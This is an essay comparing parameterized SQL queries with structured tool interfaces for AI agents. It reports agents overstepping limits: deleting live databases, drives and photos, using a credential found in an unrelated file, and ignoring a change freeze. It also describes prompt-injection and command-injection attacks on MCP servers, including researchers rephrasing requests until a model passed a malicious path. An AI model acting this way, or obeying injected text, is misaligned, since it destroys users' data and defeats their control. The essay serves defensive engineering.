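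### Column names and sort order

A placeholder can stand only for a value, not for a table or column name. The database needs these names when it prepares a statement, because it can't check or plan the query without them. In Ray and Ligatti's terms, the names are code. Dennis and colleagues know of no publicly available database software that accepts placeholders for them.

Developers run into this limit most obviously when sorting. Suppose a shop lets visitors sort products by name or price. With `ORDER BY ?` and the value `price`, the database would sort by the word "price", which is the same for every row, so the order wouldn't change. To sort by the price column, the developer has to put its name in the query text.

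FacturaScripts, an open-source accounting program, got this wrong. Other software can request its records over the web and specify a column to sort by and a direction. GCVE's *GHSA-CJFX-QHWM-HF99* (2026) reproduces the faulty code, which in outline did this:

```
if the column name contains "(" and ")":
    add it to ORDER BY unchanged
else:
    escape it, then add it to ORDER BY
```

The exception let developers sort by the result of an SQL function, such as `LOWER(name)`, which makes the sort ignore case. But nothing checked that the parentheses belonged to a harmless function. Anyone with a valid access key could send an entire query in parentheses as the "column name", and the database would run it.

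The injected query's results didn't appear directly in the response, but an attacker could still extract them. For example, the attacker could inject text that made the database pause if the first character of a stored password hash was "a". By timing the responses, the attacker could work out the hash one character at a time. NVD's *CVE-2026-25513 Detail* lists the flaw's severity as 8.3 out of 10 and the fixed version as 2025.81.

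GCVE's record recommends fixing this with an allow-list. The program accepts a requested column only if it is on the list of columns in the table, and accepts only `ASC` or `DESC` as the direction. PHP's manual also advises checking every dynamic part of a query that isn't data against a list of allowed values. An allow-list gives names much of the protection that binding gives values. The visitor can choose only among pieces of SQL that the developer has already approved.

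The same exception for parentheses turned up elsewhere in FacturaScripts a few months later, in the code that filters records. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45262* (2026) describes a test in which a key that could only read the customer list was enough to obtain the administrator's password hash and a login cookie. The cookie alone gave access to the administration pages. GitLab rates the flaw 9.9 out of 10, and in August 2026 its entry still listed no fix.

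Database makers could close this gap. Dennis and colleagues recommend extending prepared statements to cover names, and mention an unreleased prototype from 2019 that does so.

### Escape hatches and flaws in the libraries

No ORM covers all of SQL. A developer may need a complicated report or a feature that only one database has, so ORMs include escape hatches that accept raw SQL. Django's is called `raw`, and a developer can use it in either of these ways:

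```
Member.objects.raw("SELECT * FROM members WHERE u = %s", [name])
Member.objects.raw("SELECT * FROM members WHERE u = '" + name + "'")
```

The first line binds the name. The second has the same flaw as the original login form, even though the application uses an ORM. Calling a database's "prepare" function doesn't guarantee safety either. Dennis and colleagues give an example in which the program adds a visitor's text to the end of an ORDER BY clause and then prepares the whole string, so the text is already part of the template when the database receives it. The developer expects `ASC` or `DESC`, but an attacker can add a comma and a function that makes the database sleep for 1,000 seconds.

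ORMs can also have injection bugs of their own. Django's `filter` normally joins its conditions with AND, but an internal argument called `_connector` can change this to OR. Until November 2025, Django put the argument's text into the query without checking it, as Safety's *CVE-2025-64459* explains.

Django's developers didn't intend outsiders to set `_connector`, but a common Python shortcut let them. A search page might collect a visitor's choices in a dictionary, such as `{"city": "Leeds", "status": "open"}`, and pass the whole dictionary to the ORM with `filter(**choices)`. Python then treats each key as the name of an argument. If the page doesn't restrict the keys, a visitor can add one called `_connector` and write SQL as its value. *CVE-2025-64459* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10. Django fixed it by checking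 the connector against a set list of allowed values.

Django's *Archive of security issues* goes back to 2006, but its first SQL injection entry dates from August 2019. It lists 16 such entries, seven of them between September 2025 and February 2026 and none in the next six months. Several of the seven involve column aliases, the temporary names a query gives its results. Django can't bind an alias as a parameter because it is a name rather than a value. Django's security team gives the example of an application that lets users name the totals in their own reports. Such a name seems like data to the developer, who would expect the ORM to make it safe.

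Django's security team says that almost every report it now receives is a variation on an earlier vulnerability, and that reporters are clearly using language models to produce the variations. The cluster therefore doesn't mean that Django suddenly became less secure. The team is considering redesigning the code for aliases so it can stop patching individual cases.

A flaw in Drupal, a program for running websites, came even closer to the binding mechanism. Drupal uses named placeholders instead of question marks. When a query had to match any of several values, Drupal built the placeholder names partly from the labels attached to those values in the visitor's request. Akamai's *CVE-2026-9082* explains that attackers could therefore put SQL in the labels, even though Drupal handled the values separately. Searchlight Cyber's *Keys to the Kingdom* (2026) notes that visitors could exploit the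 flaw without logging in on sites that used PostgreSQL. Drupal fixed it in May 2026 by discarding the labels, which took a call to a standard PHP function, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-9082*. CISA recorded active exploitation within three days, as the vulnerability's entry in GCVE (2026) shows.

### Correct queries that return the wrong data

Binding ensures that a query keeps the structure its developer gave it. It can't ensure that the query is the right one. Suppose a customer views an invoice at an address ending in `invoice=1042`, and the application runs this:

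```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?
```

The customer changes the number to 1043 and sees someone else's invoice. The application has bound the value correctly, and 1043 is a perfectly ordinary invoice number. The query lacks a condition on who owns the invoice:

```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ? AND owner = ?
```

The owner's name in the query has to come from the application's record of who is logged in, because a customer could change a name in the web address as easily as an invoice number. An ORM will generate the query with or without the owner check. Heise online gives guessed identifiers in web addresses as an example of broken access control, the category at the top of OWASP's list. Developers can reduce the damage by giving the application's database account access to only the tables it needs, but an invoicing program's account usually needs access to every customer's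 invoices.

### Why the change was cheap

Parameterized queries had many competitors. Mitropoulos and colleagues write that researchers had proposed more than 20 defences against SQL injection by 2006, and that the number had since doubled. Many of these tried to detect attacks while the application was running. Dennis and colleagues write that runtime detection can slow an application considerably and never became widespread, and they consider prepared statements and input sanitization the two most widely accepted defences.

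Developers had to do little to adopt prepared statements. To convert the login query, a developer replaces each of the two variables, along with its quotation marks, with a question mark and passes the variables separately. The query can still use any feature of SQL, and the database needs no new tables or permissions. Developers can also convert an old application one query at a time. They can remove the escaping code, and users with an apostrophe in their name, such as O'Brien, can log in.

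Prepared statements could also make applications faster. PostgreSQL's manual introduces them as a way to optimize performance, since the database parses a statement once and can then run it many times. A query that runs only once doesn't gain from this, and preparing it separately can require an extra exchange with the database. Still, developers who didn't care about security often had a reason to use prepared statements, as well as ORMs, which save a lot of repetitive code.

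When developers switched to parameterized queries, they mainly lost the ability to take table names, column names and keywords from external input, and an allow-list restores most of that. An agent that gives up its shell loses far more, because it can then run only the commands that someone has written a tool for.

Although switching takes little work, many developers didn't switch. Dennis and colleagues found that among GitHub files that built SQL by joining text, only 27% in Java, 22% in C# and 6% in PHP inserted a table or column name, which a placeholder can't supply. Some of the other files may have joined only harmless constants, but the limits of placeholders don't obviously explain why most of them joined text.

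## What is the equivalent of a parameterized query for an agent?

The closest equivalent is a command that a developer writes in advance, with slots for the values the model may choose, together with a handler that passes those values on without joining them into a command string. The handler matters as much as the slots. Several tools published since 2025 accept separate arguments from the model but then insert them into a shell command string, which allows command injection again.

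### From the model to the disk

Suppose again that an agent has to delete a directory called `old build`, and that it has a structured tool for this. The request goes through five stages:

| Stage | What happens | What parses text |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | The model writes `{"path": "old build"}` | a JSON parser |
| Schema check | Software checks that `path` is present and is a string | nothing |
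| Handler | The tool's code receives the value `old build` | nothing, unless the code builds a new string |
| Process launch | The handler starts a program such as `rm` | a shell, if the handler uses one |
| Program | `rm` goes through its arguments | `rm`'s own option parser |

A parser for JSON, a common text format for structured data, turns the model's text into a value in memory, here a string of nine characters. The characters then have no special meaning unless a later stage puts them back into text for something else to parse, which can happen when a shell launches the program. The program can also treat a value as one of its options by mistake.

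A parameterized query has to keep each value separate from the command in only one interpreter, the database's SQL parser. An agent's action can pass through several interpreters, and the value has to stay separate until the last one has finished. Windows adds another because it gives a new program its arguments as a single line of text, while Unix systems give it a list. On Windows, Python therefore joins the list into one string, and the program splits it again.

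### Four ways to delete a directory

A developer can offer the same task through four kinds of interface, each narrower than the one before. The examples use `subprocess`, Python's standard module for starting other programs. With `shell=True`, it passes a string to the shell.

| Interface | What the model supplies | What the handler runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shell string | `rm -rf 'old build'` | `subprocess.run(command, shell=True)` |
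| Argument array | `["rm", "-rf", "old build"]` | `subprocess.run(args)` |
| Command template | `old build` | `subprocess.run(["rm", "-rf", "--", path])` |
| Purpose-built operation | `old build` | `shutil.rmtree(path)`, after checking the path |

A shell string can do anything that the agent's user account is allowed to do, and the model has to get the quoting right every time.

An argument array doesn't go through a shell, so a semicolon, space or asterisk in a directory name is just a character. The agent can't delete `old` and `build` by forgetting to quote `old build`, but it also can't use the shell's pipes and wildcards. The model still chooses the program, though, and it can choose a shell. For example, `["bash", "-c", "..."]` runs its third element as a shell command. An argument array therefore prevents the first of MITRE's two subtypes of command injection, in which the program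 is fixed and only an argument comes from outside. It does little about the second, in which the whole command comes from outside.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an example of this in its settings. MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for offering tools to models, and an MCP server is a program that offers them. To start a server on the user's machine, the agent's software reads a program name and a list of arguments from a settings file and launches that program. Anyone who can change the settings can run any program without breaking out of a string. Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* describes four kinds of attack that the company OX Security found by this route. In one, prompt injection leads a coding assistant to edit the settings. OX Security repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the protocol's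 design, and Anthropic declined.

With a command template, the developer fixes the program and its options, and the model fills in only the path. The template therefore rules out every other program. This is the closest match to `u = ? AND p = ?`, where the query is also constant and the values arrive separately. But `rm` still parses its own arguments, so the template includes a double dash (explained below).

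A purpose-built operation doesn't use a command line. Python's `shutil.rmtree`, for example, deletes a directory and everything in it by calling the operating system directly. Both this kind of operation and a command template can check that the directory belongs to the project. The check has to be based on where the path leads, because `project/../private` starts with the project's name but points outside it (`..` means "one level up").

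Anthropic got such a check wrong in mcp-server-git, its MCP server for the version-control program git. A user could restrict the server to one repository, or project folder. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) explains that versions before 2025.12.17 did not properly check requested paths against that restriction, so a caller could reach other repositories. The flaw, CVE-2025-68145, is rated "critical".

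The template, the purpose-built operation, and a handler that builds a shell string can all appear to the model as a tool called `delete_directory` with one argument, `path`. A reviewer has to read the handler's code to find out which of the three it is.

### What a schema can check

A JSON schema describes the form that a piece of JSON must have. MCP requires one for every tool's input. The schema for `delete_directory` could look like this:

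```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "path": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["path"]
}
```

The model receives this schema along with the tool's description, but it may still leave an argument out or write a number where the schema calls for text. Constrained decoding prevents such mistakes while the model is writing. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The decoder works out which tokens could still lead to valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

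```
p'(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)   if t is allowed
p'(t) = 0                                           otherwise
```

After `{"path":`, for example, the decoder allows a space or an opening quotation mark but no digit, because the schema requires a string. Inside the string it allows almost anything. Constrained decoding therefore guarantees that the model supplies one string called `path`, but that string could name any directory on the disk or contain a line of shell syntax.

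A developer can narrow this with an `enum`, a list of permitted values. If the schema permits only `old build`, `cache` and `logs`, the decoder cannot produce any other name. This is the same protection as the allow-list for sorting by column. The developer or the harness must list the possible values before the model makes the call, which is easy for a sort direction but hard for a file the agent has just created.

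Constrained decoding also protects only calls from that model. Other software can often contact an MCP server directly, so the server has to check calls against the schema again. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers reachable over the internet and found that 83 accepted malformed messages or calls that bypassed the schema.

A value can satisfy the schema and still be dangerous. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) analyses a server that fetches web pages. Its schema requires a well-formed web address, but such an address can point to the company's internal network. Another server, lanhu-mcp, takes a web address and extracts a project number from it. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that the handler added the extracted value to a file path without checking that it was a number, so a caller could reach files elsewhere on the disk. The schema covered the address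 as a whole but not the part that the handler used. The paper also notes that MCP standardizes the format of a call but doesn't enforce any match between a tool's description and its code.

Simple types would nevertheless have stopped a good deal of SQL injection. In *An Empirical Analysis of Input Validation Mechanisms in Web Applications and Languages*, Scholte, Balzarotti and colleagues (2012) collected more than 7,000 reports of SQL injection and cross-site scripting. They then read the source code of the popular open-source PHP applications with the most reports to see what kind of value each vulnerable parameter was meant to hold.

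| Expected value | SQL injection (248 parameters) | Cross-site scripting (270 parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Number, yes/no value or choice from a fixed list | 68% | 35% |
| Free text | 7% | 21% |

Single numbers made up 45% of the SQL injection parameters. Web applications commonly use whole numbers to identify users, messages and blog posts. If the program had converted each of these values to a number before building the query, the attack would have failed, because an attack string is not a whole number. Most of the remaining parameters held text with a known structure, such as a user name or web address.

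The 68% comes from a few hundred parameters in about 20 PHP applications. The full set of 7,000 reports offers weaker evidence on types. PHP, which converts between types automatically, accounted for 52% of the web applications on open-source hosting sites but almost 80% of the SQL injection reports. Java, which is stricter, accounted for 10% of the applications and 0.5% of the reports. Scholte and colleagues acknowledge that Java developers may simply have been more careful.

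Simple types would probably stop a smaller share of attacks on agents' tools. Many of those tools take file paths, web addresses and search terms, for which the schema can specify little more than "string". A type check also accepts any value of the right type, so in the invoice example it would accept 1043 in place of 1042.

### Handlers that bring the shell back

Here is a version of `delete_directory` that undoes the benefit of the structured call:

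```
def delete_directory(path):
    subprocess.run("rm -rf '" + path + "'", shell=True)
```

The model supplies one string, as the schema requires. The handler then puts it between single quotation marks in a new command, and the shell parses the result. If the directory is called `Bob's files`, the apostrophe closes the quotation early and the command fails, as the name O'Brien broke the login form. An attacker who can influence the path can close the quotation on purpose and add a command.

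Real tools have had this flaw. Hou and colleagues note that in git-mcp-server, an independent project, values meant for git could reach `child_process.exec`, a JavaScript function that passes its input to a shell (CVE-2025-53107). *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) lists a similar case, CVE-2025-52573, in a server that lets agents operate a simulated iPhone. It also lists CVE-2025-6514, which let a malicious server attack the user by sending a login address that made mcp-remote, a program on the user's side, run a command. A 2026 case, CVE-2026-22785, affected Orval, which generates program code from the description of a web service, and He and colleagues trace it to text from that description that Orval did not escape.

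Sun and colleagues found another in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer. One of its tools takes a path and contents as arguments and writes a file. The handler inserted the path into shell commands that ran with full administrative rights inside bytebot's container. Nothing in the tool's description suggests that it uses a shell.

In an attack on a project called context-sync, researchers tried to get the model to pass on a path containing a quotation mark and shell syntax. The model kept escaping the unusual characters or replacing the path with an ordinary file name, so the researchers' software rephrased the request over several rounds until the model passed the path on unchanged. A model's tendency to clean up its arguments therefore offers some protection, but it is even less dependable than an escaping function, which treats the same input the same way each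 time.

Command injection makes up a large share of the known flaws in MCP software. Seven of the 24 MCP records that He and colleagues found in the CVE list up to February 2026 were for command injection. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also covers flaws reported on GitHub. Of the 53 flaws it lists in 45 servers, 27 were command injection and two were SQL injection.

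It is much harder to say how many servers have the flaw. In March 2025, the security company Equixly (2025) reported command injection in 43% of the servers it had tested, which were among the most popular at the time. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, arrived at a far lower number for MCP's official public registry. Kraishan's scanner searched the code of 14,353 servers for suspicious patterns and flagged 152 of them, or 1.06%, for injection. Of 42 flagged cases that Kraishan checked by hand, only seven were real. Applying that ratio to the whole group gives:

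```
1.06% × 7/42 ≈ 0.18%, or about 25 servers
```

This is a low estimate, because the scanner read no more than 40 files per project and counted doubtful cases as false alarms. Two other large searches also confirmed few flaws. Hou and colleagues examined 15,452 projects and confirmed unsafe data handling of any kind in 87. Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 and confirmed 106 flaws by carrying out the attack. Their total includes command injection, path flaws and requests to internal addresses, but they left out tools whose stated purpose is to run commands.

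The gap between 43% and 0.18% has several possible causes. Equixly tested a few prominent servers when MCP was four months old, while half of the servers in Kraishan's registry have at most one star, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". Many of those are small programs that may never start another program. Popular servers tend to have more code, and in Kraishan's data larger projects were much more likely to have a serious finding of some kind. The 0.18% is therefore weak evidence about the servers that people use.

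Reported counts of SQL injection in MCP servers may also include false alarms. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara et al., 2026) ran code checkers on 222 Python servers with more than 100 stars each. SQL injection made up 6.7% of nearly 16,000 findings, but the study did not measure how many of the findings were real.

Repairs to MCP servers have been larger than the change from a concatenated query to a parameterized one. The 41 fixes Shi and colleagues examined changed an average of about 204 lines in three files, though that average includes other types of flaw, and a few big rewrites could have raised it. Developers switched to a safer implementation in 19 cases and sanitized the input instead in 17. Four of the 41 flaws were still exploitable after the fix.

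### File names that begin with a dash

Even a handler that never uses a shell can let a value become part of the command. Most command-line programs treat an argument that begins with a dash as an option. `cat -n`, for example, numbers the lines that it displays. Suppose a directory contains a file called `-n`, and a handler tries to display it:

```
subprocess.run(["cat", "-n"])
```

`cat` parses the value as an option and, with no file name, waits for typed input. This is argument injection (CWE-88 in MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses). It happens even though no shell is involved and the argument array delivers the value intact.

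The usual remedy is a double dash, which by convention marks the end of the options:

```
subprocess.run(["cat", "--", "-n"])
```

`cat` now displays the file. Writing the name as `./-n`, which means "the file `-n` in this directory", works too.

Argument injection shows that an argument array is weaker than a parameterized query. The array preserves the boundaries between arguments but doesn't mark which are options and which are values. Each program has its own rules for distinguishing them, usually based on an argument's first character. A database parses the template of a parameterized query before it uses the values, so it doesn't have to infer which parts are values.

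The double dash is also only a convention, and some programs give it another meaning. In `git diff`, it separates the versions to compare from the file names. If a handler puts a double dash before a branch name, git looks for a file with that name. The handler instead has to reject values that begin with a dash, or check that the value is the name of a branch.

Anthropic's mcp-server-git did neither until version 2025.12.17. Its tools for comparing and switching versions passed their arguments straight to git, so a caller could supply an option in place of a branch name. One `git diff` option writes the result to a file, so an attacker could use it to overwrite files. He et al. classify this flaw, CVE-2025-68144, as command injection and advise developers to use a library or to start programs without a shell. Starting git without a shell would not have prevented the attack, because git itself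 interprets the option. Their summary of the fix also includes an allow-list, which does address the problem.

Some programs run commands that they find in their input. The old Unix mail program does this with lines that start with `~!`, and `find` can also start other programs. A developer who builds a command template around such a program needs to know its special options and characters as well as the shell's. A purpose-built operation that calls a library function avoids the option parser.

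### Template strings in Python

Developers still join strings partly because argument arrays are awkward to write. Python 3.14 introduced template strings, or t-strings, which could make the safe version as convenient as the unsafe one. *PEP 750* (Baker, van Rossum and colleagues, 2024), the formal proposal for this change to Python, was accepted in April 2025.

T-strings look almost the same as Python's existing formatted strings, or f-strings. The f-string `f"cat {name}"` inserts the name immediately and produces ordinary text, so the value can no longer be distinguished from the command. The t-string `t"cat {name}"` produces an object that stores the fixed text and the value separately. The function that receives the object controls how they are combined. A database library could use the object to prepare a parameterized query.

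Humrich and Coghlan (2025), in *PEP 787*, proposed that `subprocess` should accept t-strings too:

```
subprocess.run(f"cat {name}", shell=True)   # open to command injection
subprocess.run(["cat", name])               # no shell, available today
subprocess.run(t"cat {name}")               # proposed, same effect as the line above
```

For the last line, Python would quote the value where necessary and then split the text into an argument array. If a developer combined a t-string with `shell=True`, Python would send the quoted text to a shell instead. This is escaping rather than separation, so its safety depends on the quoting matching the shell's rules. The quoting follows the rules of Unix shells, and Humrich and Coghlan show that on Windows an ampersand inside a quoted value can still start a second command.

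With `shell=True`, safe and unsafe calls would differ by a single letter, `t` or `f`, which a reviewer could easily miss. A participant in the forum discussion of *PEP 787* suggested discouraging the use of `subprocess.run` with anything but a list, and adding a separate function, `shrun`, that accepts only t-strings. A developer who passed an f-string to `shrun` would get an error instead of creating a vulnerability. `shrun` would have no equivalent of Django's `raw`, which lets developers bypass the safe interface.

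The proposal was still on hold in August 2026, and the release candidates of Python 3.15 did not include it. Humrich and Coghlan deferred it because the discussion had convinced them that t-strings might offer much of the shell's convenience for complicated commands without using a shell. They planned to try this in an experimental library first.

T-strings would not stop argument injection. If the name is `-n`, then `t"cat {name}"` becomes `["cat", "-n"]`, and the developer still has to add the double dash. T-strings would also help only where a person or program has written the fixed part of the command beforehand, and a line that an agent writes for its shell tool has no fixed part.

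## Which agent failures would structured tools prevent?

An agent with a shell can do damage in at least three ways:

- a parsing error, in which the agent intends the right action but the shell runs a different one
- a misjudgment, in which the agent chooses a harmful action without anyone prompting it to
- prompt injection, in which text the agent has read leads it to do what an attacker wants

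Structured tools prevent most parsing errors because no shell parses the values. The format of a call offers almost no protection against misjudgment or prompt injection. A tool that can't perform the harmful action helps against both, as does a handler that checks for the action and blocks it.

Agents deleted files and databases in several well-publicised cases in 2025 and 2026. Most of the details come from the people who lost the data, so the cause is often uncertain.

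### Commands that changed on the way

The Mythic Society in Bengaluru, India, keeps digital records of ancient stone inscriptions. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* (2026) reports that on 19 July 2026 the project's director was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clear an application's cache. The agent wrote a command that searched for the cache directories and started a second shell to empty each one. Shortened, it looked like this:

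```
find tmp -name "*ache*" -exec sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/*" _ {} \;
```

`$1` should have stood for the directory that `find` had just found. But the agent put it inside double quotation marks, so the first shell filled it in before the second shell started. The first shell had no value for `$1` and inserted nothing. The second shell therefore received this:

```
rm -rf ""/*
```

The command meant "delete everything, starting from the top of the file system". The deletion ran for four minutes and spread to the computer's Windows drives. The society lost about 15% of its records, including the only photographs of some sites.

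The CyberSec Guru, a small security blog, based its account on a bug report about the incident. If the account is right, a structured call would have prevented the loss. The agent would have passed the path of each cache directory to a tool like `delete_directory`, and no shell would have replaced part of it. Even an argument array would have worked, because `$1` would have reached the second shell intact. The command was also hard to check in advance because the path that the shell deleted appears nowhere in it. A handler would have the actual path to check before deleting anything.

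Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a simpler case from November 2025, in which Claude Code accidentally created a directory named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. A shell replaces an unquoted `~` with the user's home directory. A structured call with `{"path": "~"}` would have deleted only the misnamed directory, as long as the handler didn't expand `~`. Python's `shutil.rmtree` doesn't expand it, but a developer could add the expansion for convenience and bring the problem back.

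Windows adds to the risk because one shell often calls another that has different quoting rules. In February 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for a script to remove Python's cache folders, and the script erased a whole drive. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI-generated script wipes developer's hard drive* (2026), which relies on a Reddit post, attributes this to a backslash that failed to escape a quotation mark when PowerShell, the newer Windows shell, called the older one, cmd. A structured deletion tool would have helped only if the agent had used it instead of writing a script, because the tool can't prevent errors in scripts that an agent writes for people.

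A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, describes a similar loss. Codex tried to delete a small test folder called `qa,comma`, and almost everything in the workspace disappeared. The user suspects that one of the shells dropped or changed the folder's name, partly because of how long the command ran. OpenAI's staff passed the report on for investigation but didn't confirm a cause. If the user is right, a structured call would have prevented the loss.

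Some path errors have nothing to do with quoting. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment containing junctions, which are links to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. A structured tool would have prevented this only if its handler removed the links without following them. Python's `shutil.rmtree` has done that for junctions since version 3.8. As with an ORM, a library's maintainers can solve such a problem once for all its users, whereas an agent that writes its own deletion commands has to handle junctions correctly every time.

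### The right format and the wrong directory

In July 2026, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of the files in the home directory of Matt Shumer, an AI investor. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) says that during a cleanup, a sub-agent got the wrong value for `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, and then ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`.

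Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, investigated a handful of such reports. According to the explanation Willison (2026) quotes, the model usually tries to point `$HOME` to a temporary directory, then deletes the real home directory by mistake.

In Shumer's case, the command contained the full path, and the shell deleted exactly what the command specified. A tool call with `{"path": "/Users/mattsdevbox"}` would have done the same damage if the handler accepted any path. A handler that allowed deletions only inside the project would have rejected the call.

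A developer could also keep the model from writing paths. One tool could create a temporary directory and return an identifier such as `tmp-7`. A second tool could delete directories but accept only identifiers that the first tool had issued. The model could still delete the wrong temporary directory, but it could not name the home directory. This is similar to an `enum`, except that the list of permitted values grows as the agent works.

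OpenAI says these deletions are extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. They mostly happened when users had given the agent full access and turned off both the sandbox and an automatic review of risky actions. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that the company responded by steering more users toward safer permission settings, changing the model's instructions and adding further safeguards.

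### Valid calls that were bad ideas

The clearest case of misjudgment involved a structured call. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company whose customers include car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes what led up to this. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

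The volume was hosted by Railway, a cloud company. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account and reproduces the request. Its central part was this:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The agent's request was a named operation with one typed argument. The token was valid and the volume existed, so Railway's software carried out the request as it would have for any deployment script. Requiring typed calls would therefore not have prevented the deletion.

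A limited set of tools might have prevented the deletion. The agent sent its request with `curl`, a command-line program for contacting web services. If it had only had tools for editing code and testing it in staging, it could have found the token but not used it. But if its tools had included `volumeDelete` with the same access, the result would have been the same. An agent can still misuse any tool it is given, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent using Railway's own MCP server cannot "go rogue" because the server has a fixed set of tools is too strong.

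Railway responded mainly by changing what the call could do. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered narrower ones. Abdelwahab admits that the company's design made the broadest token the easiest to create. Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the API now has the same 48-hour delay. PocketOS's Jer Crane initially said the backups were gone too, but Railway says they only appeared to be unavailable and that it has since recovered the data.

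An undo period works regardless of why the agent deleted something. It would also have helped in the Mythic Society's case, if the agent had moved the files somewhere recoverable. `rm` has no undo period, but a deletion tool's handler can provide one.

In another case, the agent put the wrong value in the right field. In July 2026, a developer asked Claude Opus 5 to repair a database's structure (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1676*, 2026). The agent used Prisma, an ORM with a command-line tool that compares versions of a database's structure. For some comparisons, Prisma needs a "shadow database" that it can wipe. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

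Giving the argument a type would not have helped, because the addresses of a live and a disposable database have the same form. The invoice number in the earlier example had the same problem, since 1043 was as valid as 1042. A handler could compare the address with a list of live databases, or create the shadow database itself without taking an address from the model. The developer could also have given the agent a database login that can't delete tables.

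For some failures, there isn't enough information to tell whether structured tools would have prevented them. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Whether structured tools would have helped depends on what command the agent ran and what access it had to the database. If the freeze was only an instruction to the model, a handler that rejected every change during the freeze would have been a stronger safeguard.

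Structured tools can prevent some failures whatever their cause. In early 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop. According to Docker's account, he allowed it to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. It may have misjudged what the folder was or got a path wrong. Either way, a tool that could delete only temporary Office files would have protected the photos, as long as the agent had no other way to delete files. The tool's handler would have enforced the limit instead of relying on the model to follow Davidov's instruction.

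### The confusable deputy

The accounts of these deletions don't mention an attacker. With prompt injection, an attacker looks for input that makes the agent cause harm, so a low rate of mistakes in ordinary use is less reassuring.

David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix, because a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can try to add this separation by marking outside text as data or training models to prioritize the developers' instructions. David C considers these methods useful for making attacks harder, but he warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection entirely.

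David C therefore proposes to treat prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem rather than as code injection. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges on their behalf. The file viewer from the first section was one, and its developer could fix it with an argument array. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no such fix exists for it. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may not be a good use for a language model.

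This argument weakens the comparison between SQL injection and prompt injection, but it doesn't count against structured tools. David C recommends conventional software that limits what the system can do, and a structured tool interface is software of this kind. He gives a way to estimate the worst case, which is to ask what would happen if the attacker could use the agent's tools directly:

| Tools the agent has | What an attacker could do with them |
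|---|---|
| Weather lookup | look up the weather |
| Deletion limited to one project | delete the project |
| E-mail search and sending | read the user's e-mail and send it to anyone |
| Unrestricted shell | anything the user's account can do |

David C also describes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads e-mail from strangers should have only the tools its owner would give to a stranger. This rule is easy to apply to a program that sorts messages but much harder to apply to an assistant that answers them, because the assistant may need to search the owner's inbox, which a stranger shouldn't be able to do.

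Structured tools may also make attacks easier to notice. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, and recommends watching for failed tool calls. When a handler rejects a call, such as an attempt to delete something outside the project, that is a clear signal of a possible attack. A failed shell command is weaker evidence because shell commands often fail in ordinary work.

### An e-mail with nothing wrong in its format

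Suppose a furniture maker asks an assistant to answer an e-mail from Harrow, a timber supplier. The assistant should find whatever information Harrow wants in the user's recent messages. Harrow appears to be asking for a delivery date, but hidden text in the e-mail also asks for any prices that competitors have offered. The assistant searches the inbox and makes this call:

```
{
  "to": "orders@harrow.example",
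  "subject": "Re: Delivery date",
  "body": "Please deliver on 14 March. Northfield has offered £41,000."
}
```

The JSON is valid, all three fields contain strings as the schema requires, and the handler gives them to a mail library without using a shell. The call passes every format check, but the email still sends a competitor's price outside the company. A list of approved recipients wouldn't prevent this, because the user asked the assistant to write to Harrow.

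The schema can't prevent this because `body` has to accept any text. A developer could replace `send_email` with a narrower tool, `send_delivery_date`, which takes an order number and inserts the date into a fixed message. The handler would have to check that the order belongs to Harrow, just as the invoice query needed a condition on the owner. This tool couldn't reveal Northfield's price, but it could answer only questions about delivery dates, so the furniture maker might need dozens of such tools.

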